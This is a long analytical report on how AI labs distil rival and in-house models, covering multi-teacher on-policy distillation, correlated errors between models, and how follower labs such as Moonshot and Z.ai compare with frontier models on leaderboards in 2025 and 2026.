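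According to Lambert, Ben Thompson of the business newsletter Stratechery later claimed that distillation now happens during reinforcement learning and is becoming more important to performance. Lambert disagrees, saying that Chinese labs are not using Claude Fable or other top models as teachers at this stage, because they could not afford to and because graders are too "messy" to give a large improvement. He thinks DeepSeek's samples were so few that it probably used them to initialise an internal model or run a small experiment.

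The numbers support Lambert's claim about DeepSeek. Even if each of the 150,000 exchanges had been used to grade one answer, they would have covered less than 3% of the 5.3 million answers in R1-Zero's training.

His point about cost is less convincing. Thompson (2026), in *Who's Afraid of Chinese Models?*, gives the price of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol as $5 per million tokens read and $30 per million written. Reading a 6,000-token answer and writing a 1,000-token assessment would cost six cents, so grading 5.3 million answers would cost about $320,000, which a large lab could pay. Grading long tasks in which a model uses software would cost much more, because reading a 200,000-token record alone costs $1. Training runs have also grown since R1-Zero.

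Avoiding detection may be a bigger problem than price. Anthropic looks for many variations of one prompt arriving from coordinated accounts, and a grader that applies the same rubric to millions of answers would produce that pattern. If Anthropic closed the accounts, the training run would lose its source of reward.

A follower can avoid both problems by collecting a modest number of grades from Claude and training its own judge on them. That would fit Lambert's guess about an internal model, and the number of exchanges may therefore understate Claude's influence. The judge would start with Claude's preferences, including any systematic mistakes, and would need human grades or checkable tasks to correct those mistakes.

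### Whether followers are further behind on these tasks

If followers catch up because answers can be checked automatically, they should be closest to the frontier in mathematics and programming, and further behind in work that needs judgment. The evidence so far is thin and mixed. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) judged in *On Kimi K3* that Moonshot's newest model probably did better on benchmarks than in practical use. That fits the prediction, since most benchmarks have checkable answers, but it also fits the simpler explanation that Moonshot trained towards the tests. Few people had been able to try the model when Mowshowitz wrote.

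By contrast, The Decoder's news article *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure* reports that Kimi K3 scored close to the leading models on popular benchmarks but was far behind them in mathematics and, in an independent British test, in cyber capabilities. Programs can often check results in both fields. The Decoder suggests that these gaps could be a sign of distillation but gives no figures for them. However, K3 did earn full marks on the 2026 olympiad with repeated checking.

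Kimi K3's reported weakness in mathematics counts against only the simplest version of the prediction. Automatic checking does little to improve a model on the hardest problems if it almost always fails them. A leader with better training problems and more computing power could therefore stay ahead on difficult checkable tasks while followers matched it on easier ones. Its lead could be smaller in essay writing, where it also lacks a reliable judge.

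## 2026: learning from several teachers at once

A single teacher passes on its blind spots along with its skills, so a follower might do better with several. Suppose one model is best at mathematics, another at programming and a third at writing. A student that learned each subject from the best model would be stronger overall than any of the three, even if it never beat any teacher at that teacher's best subject. A follower could also ask all three models every question and train the student on the answer that most of them give. In 2026 several developers gave one student a different teacher for each subject, but they mostly built those teachers themselves.

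### When a majority beats its members

Suppose three teachers each answer yes-or-no questions correctly 70% of the time and make their mistakes independently. All three are right with probability $0.7^3=0.343$, and exactly two are right with probability $3\times0.7^2\times0.3=0.441$, so the majority is right 78.4% of the time. A student trained on the majority's answers could then beat each of its teachers. But if the teachers always make the same mistakes, the majority is right only 70% of the time.

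*Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) works out the cases in between. In its model, a teacher's success on a question depends partly on a factor that affects every teacher and partly on chance. If each teacher has accuracy $\alpha$, and the common factor accounts for a share $\rho$ of the variation, the error rate of a majority vote can't fall below

$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{\Phi^{-1}(1-\alpha)}{\sqrt{\rho}}\right),$$

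however many teachers vote. Here $\Phi(z)$ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below $z$. With $\alpha=0.7$ and $\rho=0.5$, this limit is about 23%. An unlimited number of such teachers would therefore be right about 77% of the time, slightly less often than three independent ones.

### How often frontier models make the same mistakes

Real models share many of their errors. *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (2026) had GPT-4o, a DeepSeek model and a Llama model decide how events in prediction markets had turned out. Each was right about 82% of the time. If their errors had been independent, a majority vote would have been right about 91% of the time, but it was right only 82.9% of the time. When the DeepSeek model was wrong, the Llama model was also wrong 77% of the time.

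Those are older models, but newer ones don't seem to make more independent errors. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) asked frontier models which of two answers was better. Errors had an average correlation of 0.42 between models from different companies and 0.40 between different Gemini models, where 0 means unrelated errors and 1 means identical ones. Using models from different companies therefore didn't make the errors more independent. In forecasting, *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, and cites typical values of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters.

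Shared errors may become a bigger problem as models improve. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. Pairs of more accurate models agreed on their errors more often, even when they came from different companies.

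A follower trained on the majority's answers could even do worse than one that copied the best model. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the best model scored 90.5%, while a majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, so the others correctly answered most of the questions that the best one missed, although some of those answers were probably lucky guesses.

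The follower can use that extra knowledge only if there is a way to tell which model is right. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) found that at least one of 15 frontier models correctly answered about 97% of the questions in two tests. But sending each question to the model that seemed most likely to answer it correctly brought almost no gain.

In programming and mathematics, a follower can ask every model and keep whichever answer passes an automatic check. Three independent teachers that are each right 70% of the time would give it at least one right answer to 97.3% of the questions. On tasks without an automatic check, it could use one rival's model to judge another's answers, but the judge would miss errors that both models make. Kim and colleagues found that model judges overrated weaker models because they accepted wrong answers that matched their own.

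### How on-policy distillation works

Most of the 2026 experiments with several teachers used on-policy distillation. It has four steps:

1. The student writes an answer to a prompt.
2. The teacher reads the answer and computes the probability that it would have given to each token the student chose. It writes nothing itself, so this is quick.
3. The training software compares the two models' probabilities. If the student gave a token probability $p$ and the teacher gave it $q$, the token's advantage is $\log q-\log p$.
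4. Training makes tokens with a positive advantage more probable and tokens with a negative advantage less probable.

If the student gave a token a probability of 0.5 and the teacher gave it 0.05, the advantage is −2.3. If the teacher gave it 0.8, the advantage is +0.47. The student therefore gets a separate correction for every token, whereas GRPO gives a single reward for the whole answer.

Averaged over the student's answers, these updates reduce the reverse Kullback–Leibler divergence:

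$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)=\sum_a p(a)\log\frac{p(a)}{q(a)}.$$

Ordinary probability matching weights each token by the teacher's probability, so it mainly penalises the student for neglecting things the teacher would write. The reverse version weights each token by the student's probability, so it mainly penalises the student for writing things the teacher would not. Under the reverse version, a small student that can't reproduce everything its teacher does can concentrate on a few good approaches.

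With several teachers, according to Song and Zheng, the ordinary divergence trains the student towards the arithmetic mean of the teachers' probabilities, and the reverse divergence trains it towards their geometric mean, rescaled to add up to 1. If there are two possible tokens, and one teacher gives the first a probability of 0.9 while another gives it 0.01, the arithmetic mean is 0.455 but the rescaled geometric mean is only 0.23. With the reverse divergence, a teacher that is confidently wrong can therefore outweigh one that is right.

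For this reason, developers usually send each prompt to one specialist instead of blending all the teachers. *Distill What You Trust* (Sun, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) compared the two approaches using specialists in mathematics, programming and following instructions. The student started with an average score of 24.9, and the specialists averaged 30.5 when each answered questions in its own subject. A student trained with equal weight on all three teachers reached 28.0, while one trained on each subject by its specialist reached 30.2.

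Some prompts need several skills, such as a calculation that the model must check with code and present in a fixed format. For these, Sun and colleagues gave more weight at each token to the specialists whose probabilities had moved furthest from the starting model's, relative to each specialist's usual change. On training data that mixed skills in this way, the student reached 30.4.

### Combining a lab's own specialists

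*MOPD* (Ma, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes how the Chinese company Xiaomi trained a model using several specialist teachers. Reinforcement learning on several subjects at once tends to improve one at the expense of another, and training on them in sequence can make the model forget the earlier ones. Xiaomi therefore fine-tuned one general model and trained several copies of it with reinforcement learning, each in a single subject. It then trained the original general model by on-policy distillation, using the matching specialist as the teacher for each prompt.

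The researchers first tested this on Qwen3-30B-A3B, with these results:

| Test | Student before distillation | Specialist | Student after distillation |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 45.4% | 54.8% | 51.5% |
| AIME 2026 (mathematics) | 54.5% | 63.7% | 65.3% |
| IFBench (instructions) | 42.7% | 78.4% | 77.9% |
| IFEval (instructions) | 84.2% | 95.5% | 93.8% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software) | 35.8% | 51.2% | 50.4% |

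The student scored slightly below its specialists on four of the five tests, but it was probably better overall than any one of them because it combined nearly all of their skills. On average, it recovered 94% of the specialists' gains, compared with 88% for joint reinforcement learning on all three subjects. With the much larger MiMo-V2-Flash (309 billion parameters), the student beat its specialists on five of seven tests. Its largest lead was 1.8 points, and it trailed by 2.2 points on IFBench.

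A developer can also repeat the process. Ma and colleagues trained the combined student further with reinforcement learning in mathematics and instruction following, which produced specialists that were better on average than the first ones. They then distilled these specialists into the student again, raising its share of the original specialists' gains from 94% to 99%. As in expert iteration, each round raises the limit on the student's performance.

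Many developers have adopted some form of this. Hugging Face's *Distillation in 2026 (so far)* (2026), a community article, lists DeepSeek-V4 and Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra, which had more than ten specialist teachers. GLM-5 used an earlier version of itself as the teacher to recover skills it had lost later in training. *MOPD-Router* (2026) adds Kimi K3 to the list. According to the Hugging Face article, the teachers are usually the same size as the student and come from the same base model. Most of these developers are follower labs, but here they are combining abilities from their own reinforcement learning, not copying frontier models.

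### Students that passed their teachers

In *Learning beyond Teacher*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) report the clearest success with multiple teachers. They used reinforcement learning to train one copy of Qwen3-4B in mathematics and another in programming, then distilled both specialists into the original model. The student beat the mathematics specialist on all four mathematics tests and the programming specialist on all three programming tests.

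They achieved this by changing the target of the training. Let $r$ be the probability that the model gave a token before reinforcement learning, and $q$ the probability that the specialist gives it afterwards. The student trains towards a probability $p$ with

$$\log p=\log q+(\lambda-1)(\log q-\log r),$$

rescaled so that the probabilities add up to 1. With $\lambda=1$, this is ordinary on-policy distillation. With $\lambda$ above 1, the student continues in the direction in which reinforcement learning moved the specialist. Yang and colleagues call this reward extrapolation and used $\lambda=1.25$. Suppose there are two possible next steps, and reinforcement learning raised the probability of the better one from 0.4 to 0.6. The student's target is then 0.65.

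The ceiling argument doesn't apply in its usual form, because the best possible student is no longer a copy of the teacher. But extrapolation also exaggerates any mistakes that reinforcement learning introduced, and setting $\lambda$ to 1.5 sometimes made training unstable and results worse.

The student led by only 1.7 points on average in mathematics and 0.8 in programming. To test whether the specialists had simply stopped training too early, Yang and colleagues gave the mathematics specialist another 100 steps of reinforcement learning, which raised its average from 46.0% to 46.9%. A student distilled from the original specialist with extrapolation reached 48.0% in 50 steps. The method was much less successful with a larger teacher. A 4-billion-parameter student taught by Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct-2507, which scored 59.7% in mathematics, reached 45.3%.

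Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) report in *Dr. OPD* that a student surpassed a larger teacher, though it had only one teacher and its training also used answer checking. A teacher's correction may fix a serious error or only reflect a preference for different wording. For each token, their method therefore tests whether the teacher's correction would change the student's parameters in roughly the same direction as the reward for right answers. It gives more weight to corrections that pass this test and less to the rest.

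With this method, a 1.7-billion-parameter student averaged 35.0% on five mathematics tests, against 34.1% for its 4-billion-parameter teacher and 25.3% for a student trained by ordinary on-policy distillation. In programming, the student trained with this method scored 48.4%, below the teacher's 52.7%.

There are several reasons not to make much of the lead in mathematics:

- Wang and colleagues saved the student every ten steps and reported the version that did best on the test questions themselves, which favours the student.
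- They tried five settings for the strength of the weighting, and the student beat its teacher with only one of them.
- The teacher was far from its own limit. After reinforcement learning, a model of the same size and origin scored 55.2% on the same tests.

The last of these experimental results is harder to dismiss, because a 4-billion-parameter student then learned from that stronger version and scored 57.8%. The student's advantage over its teacher still depended on the checked answers as well as the teacher's corrections.

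### What gets lost in the combination

Other students recovered much less of their teachers' skill. *Open-MOPD* (Gao, Chi and colleagues, 2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter model with three specialists, and the plain method recovered only 35.6% of the specialists' gains. Instruction following suffered most. Instruction-following prompts made up 20.3% of the total, but their answers were short, so they supplied only 0.99% of the tokens the student learned from. Nearly all the tokens came from long mathematical solutions and programs.

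Gao and colleagues raised the recovery to 83.4% by giving short answers more weight, shifting effort towards the subjects where the student was furthest behind, and updating the student's probabilities more often. The student still averaged 31.2, compared with 32.4 for the specialists. Careful training can therefore fix most of the imbalance, but a student with several teachers doesn't automatically match each one in its specialty.

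Some subjects also interfere with each other. Tian, Liu and colleagues (2026) found in *Beyond Domain-Routed Supervision* that mathematics and programming combined well, but that adding either to medicine lowered the student's medical score below what it reached with the medical teacher alone. The two teachers' corrections often changed the same parameters in opposite directions. When the researchers weakened the conflicting corrections, the medical score was 5.6 to 8.8 points higher than with the plain method.

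On-policy distillation may not be necessary. *Rethinking Self-Distillation for Multi-Teacher Capability Merging* (Xie, Friedman and colleagues at Apple and Duke University, 2026) compared it with fine-tuning the student on the specialists' correct answers. Across four models and eleven tests, the two methods were almost equally accurate, but the on-policy one took 15 to 23 times as much processor time to train. The researchers argue that earlier studies had not tuned the simpler method properly. Changing its learning rate, the size of each training step, moved its score by up to 11.3 points.

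That helps an outsider, because fine-tuning needs only text. Xie and colleagues also found that with teachers larger than the student, fine-tuning recovered most of the teachers' gains, while on-policy distillation recovered a smaller share. Fine-tuning did more damage in other subjects, however. Their main comparison also used teachers from the same base model as the student, so it is only partial evidence about using a rival's model as the teacher.

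### Rivals' models as teachers

A lab can read its own specialists' probabilities for every token, compare each specialist with the model it started from, and run them as often as it likes. A rival's closed model provides only text, which rules out both the token-by-token corrections and the reward extrapolation. A rival's open-weight model provides its probabilities too, but it may be well behind the best closed models.

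An outside teacher can be a bad match even when its probabilities are available. Ma and colleagues replaced their mathematics specialist with Qwen3-235B-A22B, a larger model that was better at mathematics. The student then scored 51.6% on the 2026 AIME, lower than before distillation, compared with 65.3% when it learned from the weaker specialist. Another version of the training collapsed, leaving the student below 1%. The outside teacher's probabilities differed from the student's about five times as much as the specialist's did, so most of its corrections were about what not to write. This was only one pair of models, and the larger teacher in Yang and colleagues' experiment helped its students a great deal.

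Followers often use outside models at an earlier stage. In its Qwen3-30B-A3B experiment, Xiaomi first fine-tuned the general model on text that included answers from OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b and other open models. The specialists started from that model and improved through their own reinforcement learning.

Whether a student could surpass several rival frontier models by learning from all of them depends on how much the rivals' strengths differ and how much of the gap to them the student can close. Suppose each of three rivals scores 90 in a different field and 80 in the other two, for an average of 83.3. A student that starts at 60 in every field and learns each field from the best rival would have to close 78% of the gap to 90 to match that average. If it closed 83.4%, as in the improved version of Open-MOPD, it would score 85 in every field and beat all three rivals overall, while trailing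 the best one in each field. If it closed 35.6%, as with the plain method, it would score only 71.

If the rivals scored 88 instead of 80 in their weaker fields, the follower would have to close 96% of the gap. Combining teachers therefore helps most when their strengths are very different, but frontier models share errors, which suggests that their strengths are often similar.

Alibaba's document parser OvisOCR2 is a small example of a student that surpassed more than one outside teacher, though it did not learn only from them. Land's puzzle system successfully combined rival frontier models, but nobody trained a student on its answers.

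The main experiments by Ma, Gao and Yang and their colleagues used specialists that came from the student's own starting model, so they provide little evidence about learning from rival frontier models. A fairer test would train one student on checked answers from several rivals and another on the same number of checked answers from the best rival alone, then compare both students with all the teachers on new problems. The test would also need to include tasks without automatic checks, to show whether any advantage from using several teachers came from their variety or mostly from the checking.

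## 2024 to 2026: follower labs at or near the top of the rankings

Experiments can show whether a student outscores a particular teacher, but judging whether a follower lab has reached the frontier requires comparing its released models with everyone else's. From 2025, Chinese labs took or shared first place in several rankings based on people's votes. They also came within a few points of the leader on a broad index of test scores, but they did not lead any such index. Outsiders rarely knew how much a rival's model had contributed to the Chinese labs' models.

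Two organisations produced most of these rankings. Arena runs Chatbot Arena and other rankings decided by votes. Artificial Analysis, a testing company, publishes the Intelligence Index, a weighted average of each model's scores on about ten tests.

| Model | Best placing | Margin | How long | What is known of the teacher | Elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1, January 2025 | Joint first in Chatbot Arena, adjusted for style | Tie | About four weeks at most | Mostly DeepSeek's own models | Behind OpenAI's o1 in science |
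| Grok 4, July 2025 | First on the Intelligence Index | 3 points | About four weeks | Undisclosed | Joint third in Chatbot Arena |
| Kimi K2 Thinking, November 2025 | Second on the Intelligence Index | Just behind GPT-5 | Under two weeks | Anthropic alleges that its maker used Claude | Record score on a customer-support test |
| GLM-5.2, June 2026 | First in Design Arena's web-page ranking | About 10 Elo points | Unclear | Anthropic alleges that its maker used Claude | 9 points behind on the Intelligence Index |
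| Kimi K3, July 2026 | First in Arena's web-coding ranking | 48 Elo points | Unclear | Disputed | Third on the Intelligence Index, weak in hard mathematics |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, October 2026 | Fourth on the Intelligence Index | – | About a month | Further training of K3 | 18 points behind on the revised index |

### DeepSeek V3 and R1

DeepSeek V3, released in December 2024, answered questions without writing out long reasoning first. DeepSeek compared it with other models of that kind and reported that V3 scored 90.2% on MATH, against 78.3% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 74.6% for GPT-4o. Sonnet scored higher on the science questions of GPQA, with 65.0% against V3's 59.1%. The comparison did not include OpenAI's reasoning model o1, which scored about twice as high as V3 on the 2024 AIME. DeepSeek had fine-tuned V3 on reasoning from an early version of its own R1 model, so some of V3's skill in mathematics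 was distilled from another DeepSeek model.

R1 came out a month later and ranked third in Chatbot Arena. It shared first place with o1 and a Google model in the version of the ranking that discounts length and formatting. In DeepSeek's own tests, R1 beat o1 by 0.6 points on the 2024 AIME but scored lower on the 2025 AIME and on GPQA (71.5% against 75.7%). The Arena ranking did not include o3, a stronger model that OpenAI had already announced with a GPQA score of 87.7% but did not release to the public until April.

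OpenAI said that month that it had seen evidence of DeepSeek distilling its models, but did not publish the evidence. OpenAI hid o1's full reasoning from users, and R1-Zero had learned competition mathematics almost entirely through reinforcement learning. R1 therefore probably did not get most of its ability in mathematics by copying o1.

### American latecomers

Elon Musk founded xAI in 2023, years after OpenAI and Anthropic started. Its Grok 3 took first place in Chatbot Arena in February 2025. In July, Grok 4 led the Intelligence Index with 73 points, ahead of OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro at 70 each. GPT-5 overtook it in August. These results show that a latecomer can reach the top of a broad index, but xAI published too little about its training data at the time to show whether either Grok model had overtaken a teacher.

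Meta's most prominent result of 2025 came in April, when it entered a specially tuned version of Llama 4 in Chatbot Arena and ranked second. The publicly released version later ranked 32nd.

Thinking Machines is a clearer example of a Western lab learning from a rival. *Moonshot's Kimi K3 pushes Chinese AI into Fable-level territory* (Gordon, 2026) reports that the lab used Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 to generate early training data for its Inkling model, which came out in July 2026. Inkling did not come near the top of the rankings.

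### Kimi K2 Thinking and GLM-5.2

Moonshot released Kimi K2 Thinking in November 2025. Pandaily's *Kimi K2 Thinking Ranks No. 2 Globally, No. 1 Among Open-Source Models* reports that it scored 67 on the Intelligence Index, behind only GPT-5. It also scored 93% on a test of telecoms customer support, the highest result Artificial Analysis had recorded. OpenAI's GPT-5.1 and Google's Gemini 3 Pro overtook it on the index within two weeks.

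K2 Thinking ranked second on the index, above every Claude model. Its developer, Moonshot, is one of five Chinese companies that Anthropic has accused of distilling Claude. If Claude's outputs contributed substantially to K2 Thinking, then a student had passed its teacher on a broad set of tests. But Anthropic's accusation concerns the company, and it is not known how much Claude contributed to this model.

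GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai (also called Zhipu), followed in June 2026. Gizmochina (2026) reports that it took first place in a ranking by Design Arena, a site where people vote on web pages without knowing which model made them. Its Elo score was about 1,360, compared with about 1,350 for Claude Fable 5. A ten-point lead means voters would prefer GLM-5.2's page to Claude Fable 5's about 51% of the time.

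Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) went further and credited GLM-5.2 with matching Claude Opus 4.8 at agentic work, in which a model carries out long tasks using software. Later figures don't support this. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* (2026), which announced the company's next model, lists scores for both GLM-5.2 and Opus 4.8 on 19 tests, and Opus 4.8 scored higher on 15. Some scores were close, such as those on a test of using a computer's command line (84.6 against 82.7). But on a test of very long programming tasks, Opus 4.8 scored 40 and GLM-5.2 scored 13.

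### Kimi K3

Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026. It has 2.8 trillion parameters, more than any earlier open-weight model. Analysts had not expected a Chinese model as powerful as Claude Fable 5 until early 2027, according to Gordon.

K3 entered Arena's web-coding ranking at the top, the first Chinese model to do so. The Decoder's *Moonshot's Kimi K3 outperforms Fable 5 in frontend code* lists scores of 1,679 for K3, 1,631 for Fable 5 and 1,618 for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. At those scores, voters would prefer K3's page to Fable 5's about 57% of the time. People can judge a web page better than a medical answer because they can see whether it looks good and the buttons work, though they can't see whether the code is secure or easy to maintain.

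K3 came third on the Intelligence Index with 57 points, behind Fable 5 (60) and GPT-5.6 Sol (59), according to Artificial Analysis' *Four frontier launches in eight days* (2026). It scored one point more than Opus 4.8 at about half the cost per task. In individual tests, Artificial Analysis ranked it first at automating business software and second at long office tasks. Later in July, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 took first place on the index with 61 points, as *Claude Debuts Another Opus* reports, which moved K3 to fourth.

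Moonshot says its K3 model trails Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol overall and is noticeably less satisfying to use than either. It published results on 35 tests. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, by the blogger scaling01 (2026), counts K3 ahead of Opus 4.8 on 30 of them, GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Fable 5 on 12. K3 lost to Fable 5 even on Moonshot's own programming test, 72.9 to 76.9.

The choice of tests also favoured K3. As scaling01 points out, 24 of the 35 concern vision or agentic work, and none is a serious test of mathematics. Epoch AI then ran K3 on the hardest level of FrontierMath, a collection of expert mathematics problems. K3 solved about 39%, while some models from OpenAI and Anthropic solved close to 90%. It also trailed the seven-month-old GPT-5.2 Pro on FrontierMath. K3 fell well behind in the British cyber test that The Decoder reported, too.

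The gap seems smaller in everyday use. In *Open models recap*, Florian Brand of the AI company Prime Intellect told Lambert that K3 wrote simpler, more readable code than OpenAI's models but missed unusual cases that those models caught. For his programming work, he placed K3 at about the level of GPT-5.4 or GPT-5.5, somewhat behind the newest models.

Voters' opinions of K3 also depended on the task. 0dev, a small news site, reports that K3 ranked only 11th in Arena's general ranking, with 1,485 points against 1,508 for Fable 5 in first place. With a gap that small, voters would still prefer K3's answer to Fable 5's about 47% of the time.

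### Whether K3 passed its teacher

On 22 July, Michael Kratsios, the White House science and technology adviser, alleged that Moonshot had distilled Fable 5 on a large scale. Chow (2026) notes in *Trump tech official accuses China’s Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic* that Kratsios presented no evidence that Fable 5's outputs were used to train K3, and that AI researchers disagreed about whether the timing made this possible.

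Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June, 37 days before Moonshot announced K3. For part of that time nobody could use it because the American government had temporarily restricted its export. Artificial Analysis listed it as unavailable on 16 June, and a week later the government was still debating how to allow its release. Fable 5 was therefore available for a few days in June and then for at most about three weeks before K3's launch.

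Moonshot could hardly have used Fable 5 in K3's main training, which must have started much earlier for a model of this size, but it could have used it for a small amount of late fine-tuning. Lambert's view that Fable 5 came too late to have taught K3 is therefore plausible, but the dates don't prove it.

Kimi K3's known teachers were Moonshot's own models. According to genaiassembling's *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report*, Moonshot trained nine teachers, one for each combination of three subject areas and three levels of reasoning effort, and distilled them into a single model. This resembles Xiaomi's method, and it does not rule out that Moonshot used Claude's outputs earlier.

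If Kratsios is right, K3 passed its teacher in web design and on a third of the tests Moonshot chose, but remained behind it overall. If the teacher was an older Claude model, K3 compares better, but that depends on the index. K3 is a point ahead of Opus 4.8 on the Intelligence Index. On Epoch's Capabilities Index, scaling01 calculated a preliminary score of 155.5 for K3 from its early test results. Epoch AI gives Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, a score of 155.6 and Claude Opus 4.7, from April, 156.3. By that measure, K3 was about level with a Claude model five months older.

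### Olympiad claims

Two other Chinese companies, Huawei and the social media company Xiaohongshu, made claims about their systems' performance at the July 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad. Even a perfect score would not put a system ahead of the frontier, because Claude Fable 5 also got one, as did Kimi K3 with repeated checking. The grading also matters, as Nvidia's entry showed.

### The position in November 2026

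Moonshot announced K3.1 Pro, a further-trained version of K3, on 23 October. Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3.1 Pro* gives it 55 points and fourth place on the Intelligence Index. Franzen (2026) reported in *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* that this score put it ahead of GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI had released in September.

A month later, Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* gave K3.1 Pro a score of 47 and the leader, Claude Fable 5.2, a score of 65, with models from OpenAI, Google and Meta between them. K3.1 Pro had dropped because Artificial Analysis changed its tests, not because the model had become worse.

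Artificial Analysis had been making the index harder since the summer. Fable 5 scored 60 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 59 in July, but they scored 50 and 47 on the September version. That version also raised the weight of tests with private questions or answers from 40% to 45%, which makes it harder for a developer to train a model specifically to score well on the index.

The version in use when K3.1 Pro came out had ten tests. Its successor, according to Artificial Analysis, has nine and gives equal weight to knowledge work, coding, science and general ability. It drops a test of professional tasks on which the original K3 had come third and adds new tests of programming and of scientific work on a computer. It also keeps only harder subsets of some existing science questions.

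Tom's Hardware says that Chinese models did slightly worse on added tests such as Omniscience, which measures how often a model makes things up. But an earlier version of Omniscience was already in the index in October, so it can explain at most part of the change. The followers are also not generally weak on private tests. In September, Z.ai's GLM-5.3 scored 62.2% on the private test of business software, against 68.5% for GPT-6 Astra.

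The 18-point gap in November can't be compared directly with K3's three-point gap in July, because the November questions were harder and the leader was a newer model. EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026) reports a gap of only 11 to 12 points behind "the leading closed models", perhaps because it did not compare K3.1 Pro with Fable 5.2. By either figure, K3.1 Pro was much further from first place than its October ranking had suggested.

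### Measuring the lag in months

Lag is easier to compare over time than points are. The usual method is to ask when the frontier first reached the follower's present score. Frontier models rarely have exactly that score, so one estimates a date between two of them. If the frontier reached $s_1$ at time $t_1$ and a higher score $s_2$ at time $t_2$, and the follower reaches a score $s$ between them at time $T$, then

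$$\text{lag}=T-\left(t_1+\frac{s-s_1}{s_2-s_1}\,(t_2-t_1)\right).$$

Suppose a frontier model scored 150 ten months ago and another scored 154 six months ago. The frontier would have passed 153 about seven months ago, so a follower that reaches 153 today is seven months behind.

Applied to K3, this method gives very different answers for the two indexes:

| Follower | Measure | Estimated lag |
|---|---|---|
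| Chinese models since 2023 | Epoch's index | 7 months on average, ranging from 4 to 14 |
| Open-weight models since January 2026 | Epoch's index | 4 months on average |
| Kimi K3, July 2026 | Epoch's index | 4.4 to 5.3 months |
| Kimi K3, July 2026 | Intelligence Index | 1.2 to 1.6 months |
| GLM-5.3, compared with Claude Opus 5.5 | Epoch's assessment | 6 to 7 months |

Epoch AI found that every model at the frontier of its index since 2023 came from the United States. It measured the average lag of open-weight models in 2026 as equivalent to 8 points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. The figures for K3 come from scaling01, and Tom's Hardware reports the figure for GLM-5.3.

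K3's lag is shorter on the Intelligence Index partly because K3 was good at agentic work and short programming tasks, which by scaling01's count made up 58% of that index. Its score on Epoch's index included its poor results on FrontierMath. The shorter lag may be more useful to a company that wants a programming assistant, while the longer one is a better measure of general ability.

Stanford's 2026 AI Index describes the gap between American and Chinese models as "effectively closed", according to Tech Jacks Solutions. That judgment is based on benchmark percentages, where a difference of a few points can correspond to several months of progress. In the podcast with Lambert, Brand complained that people on each side of the argument choose the benchmarks that suit them, so the same model can seem level with the frontier or a year behind it.

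All these methods can also underestimate the lag because they use release dates. Anthropic gave a few partners access to its Mythos Preview model in April 2026, but its own staff had been using a version since February. scaling01 estimates that Mythos Preview would score about 161 on Epoch's index, well above K3. If Moonshot continued to improve at its earlier rate, it would reach that score in late December 2026, more than eight months after Mythos Preview's release, compared with a lag of about five months by the usual method.

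By November, Tom's Hardware estimated that Chinese models might be up to nine months behind. But EconoTimes, citing a different index, reported that K3.1 Pro had taken only 93 days to match an American model. Estimates this far apart make it hard to tell whether the lag was growing.

### Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3 Opus

A smaller model has clearly overtaken a larger one from the same company. Anthropic released Claude 3 Opus, then its largest model, in March 2024 and the mid-sized Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June. In Anthropic's tests, Sonnet scored 59.4% on GPQA against 50.4% for Opus, and 71.1% on MATH against 60.1%. It cost a fifth as much to use. Voters in Chatbot Arena also ranked it above Opus, and Anthropic did not release a better Opus model until May 2025.

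If Opus taught Sonnet, as Interconnects believes, the student surpassed its teacher in general. But Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (January 2025) that no larger or more expensive model was involved in training Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Amodei was in a position to know, although he also had a commercial reason to play down distillation. The case shows that a newer, smaller model can beat an older, larger one, but it is doubtful evidence that a student can surpass its teacher.

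Claude Fable 5 may be a better example of what distillation can do inside a company. Gordon describes it as based on the more restricted Mythos 5, and scaling01 guesses that it is a smaller model distilled from Mythos Preview. On Epoch's index, Fable 5 scores 160 and Mythos Preview an estimated 161, a difference well within the margin of error. If the guess is right, a distilled model led the public rankings in June 2026. It could rank first without clearly surpassing its teacher because Anthropic had not released the teacher to the public.

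## 2026: whether reliance on distillation keeps a follower in second place

By late 2026, Chinese labs ranked near the top of the broad indexes but led none of them. Zhang Yiming, the founder of ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, reportedly thinks that distilling rivals' models keeps a lab from taking the lead. Others see distillation as a stage that a follower can outgrow. That autumn, Anthropic and OpenAI made their models much harder to distill, which partly tested both views.

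### A moving target

A follower's gap in points depends on its lag and on how fast the frontier is moving:

$$\text{gap}=\text{speed of the frontier}\times\text{lag}.$$

If the frontier gains 15 index points a year, a follower four months behind trails by five points. If the frontier speeds up to 30 points a year, the same lag puts the follower ten points behind. If the frontier stops advancing, a follower that only copies catches up after four months and then stops improving too.

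To take the lead, a follower has to add something of its own. If it copies its way to the frontier's old level and then improves its model by $h$ points, the gap shrinks to

$$\text{speed}\times\text{lag}-h.$$

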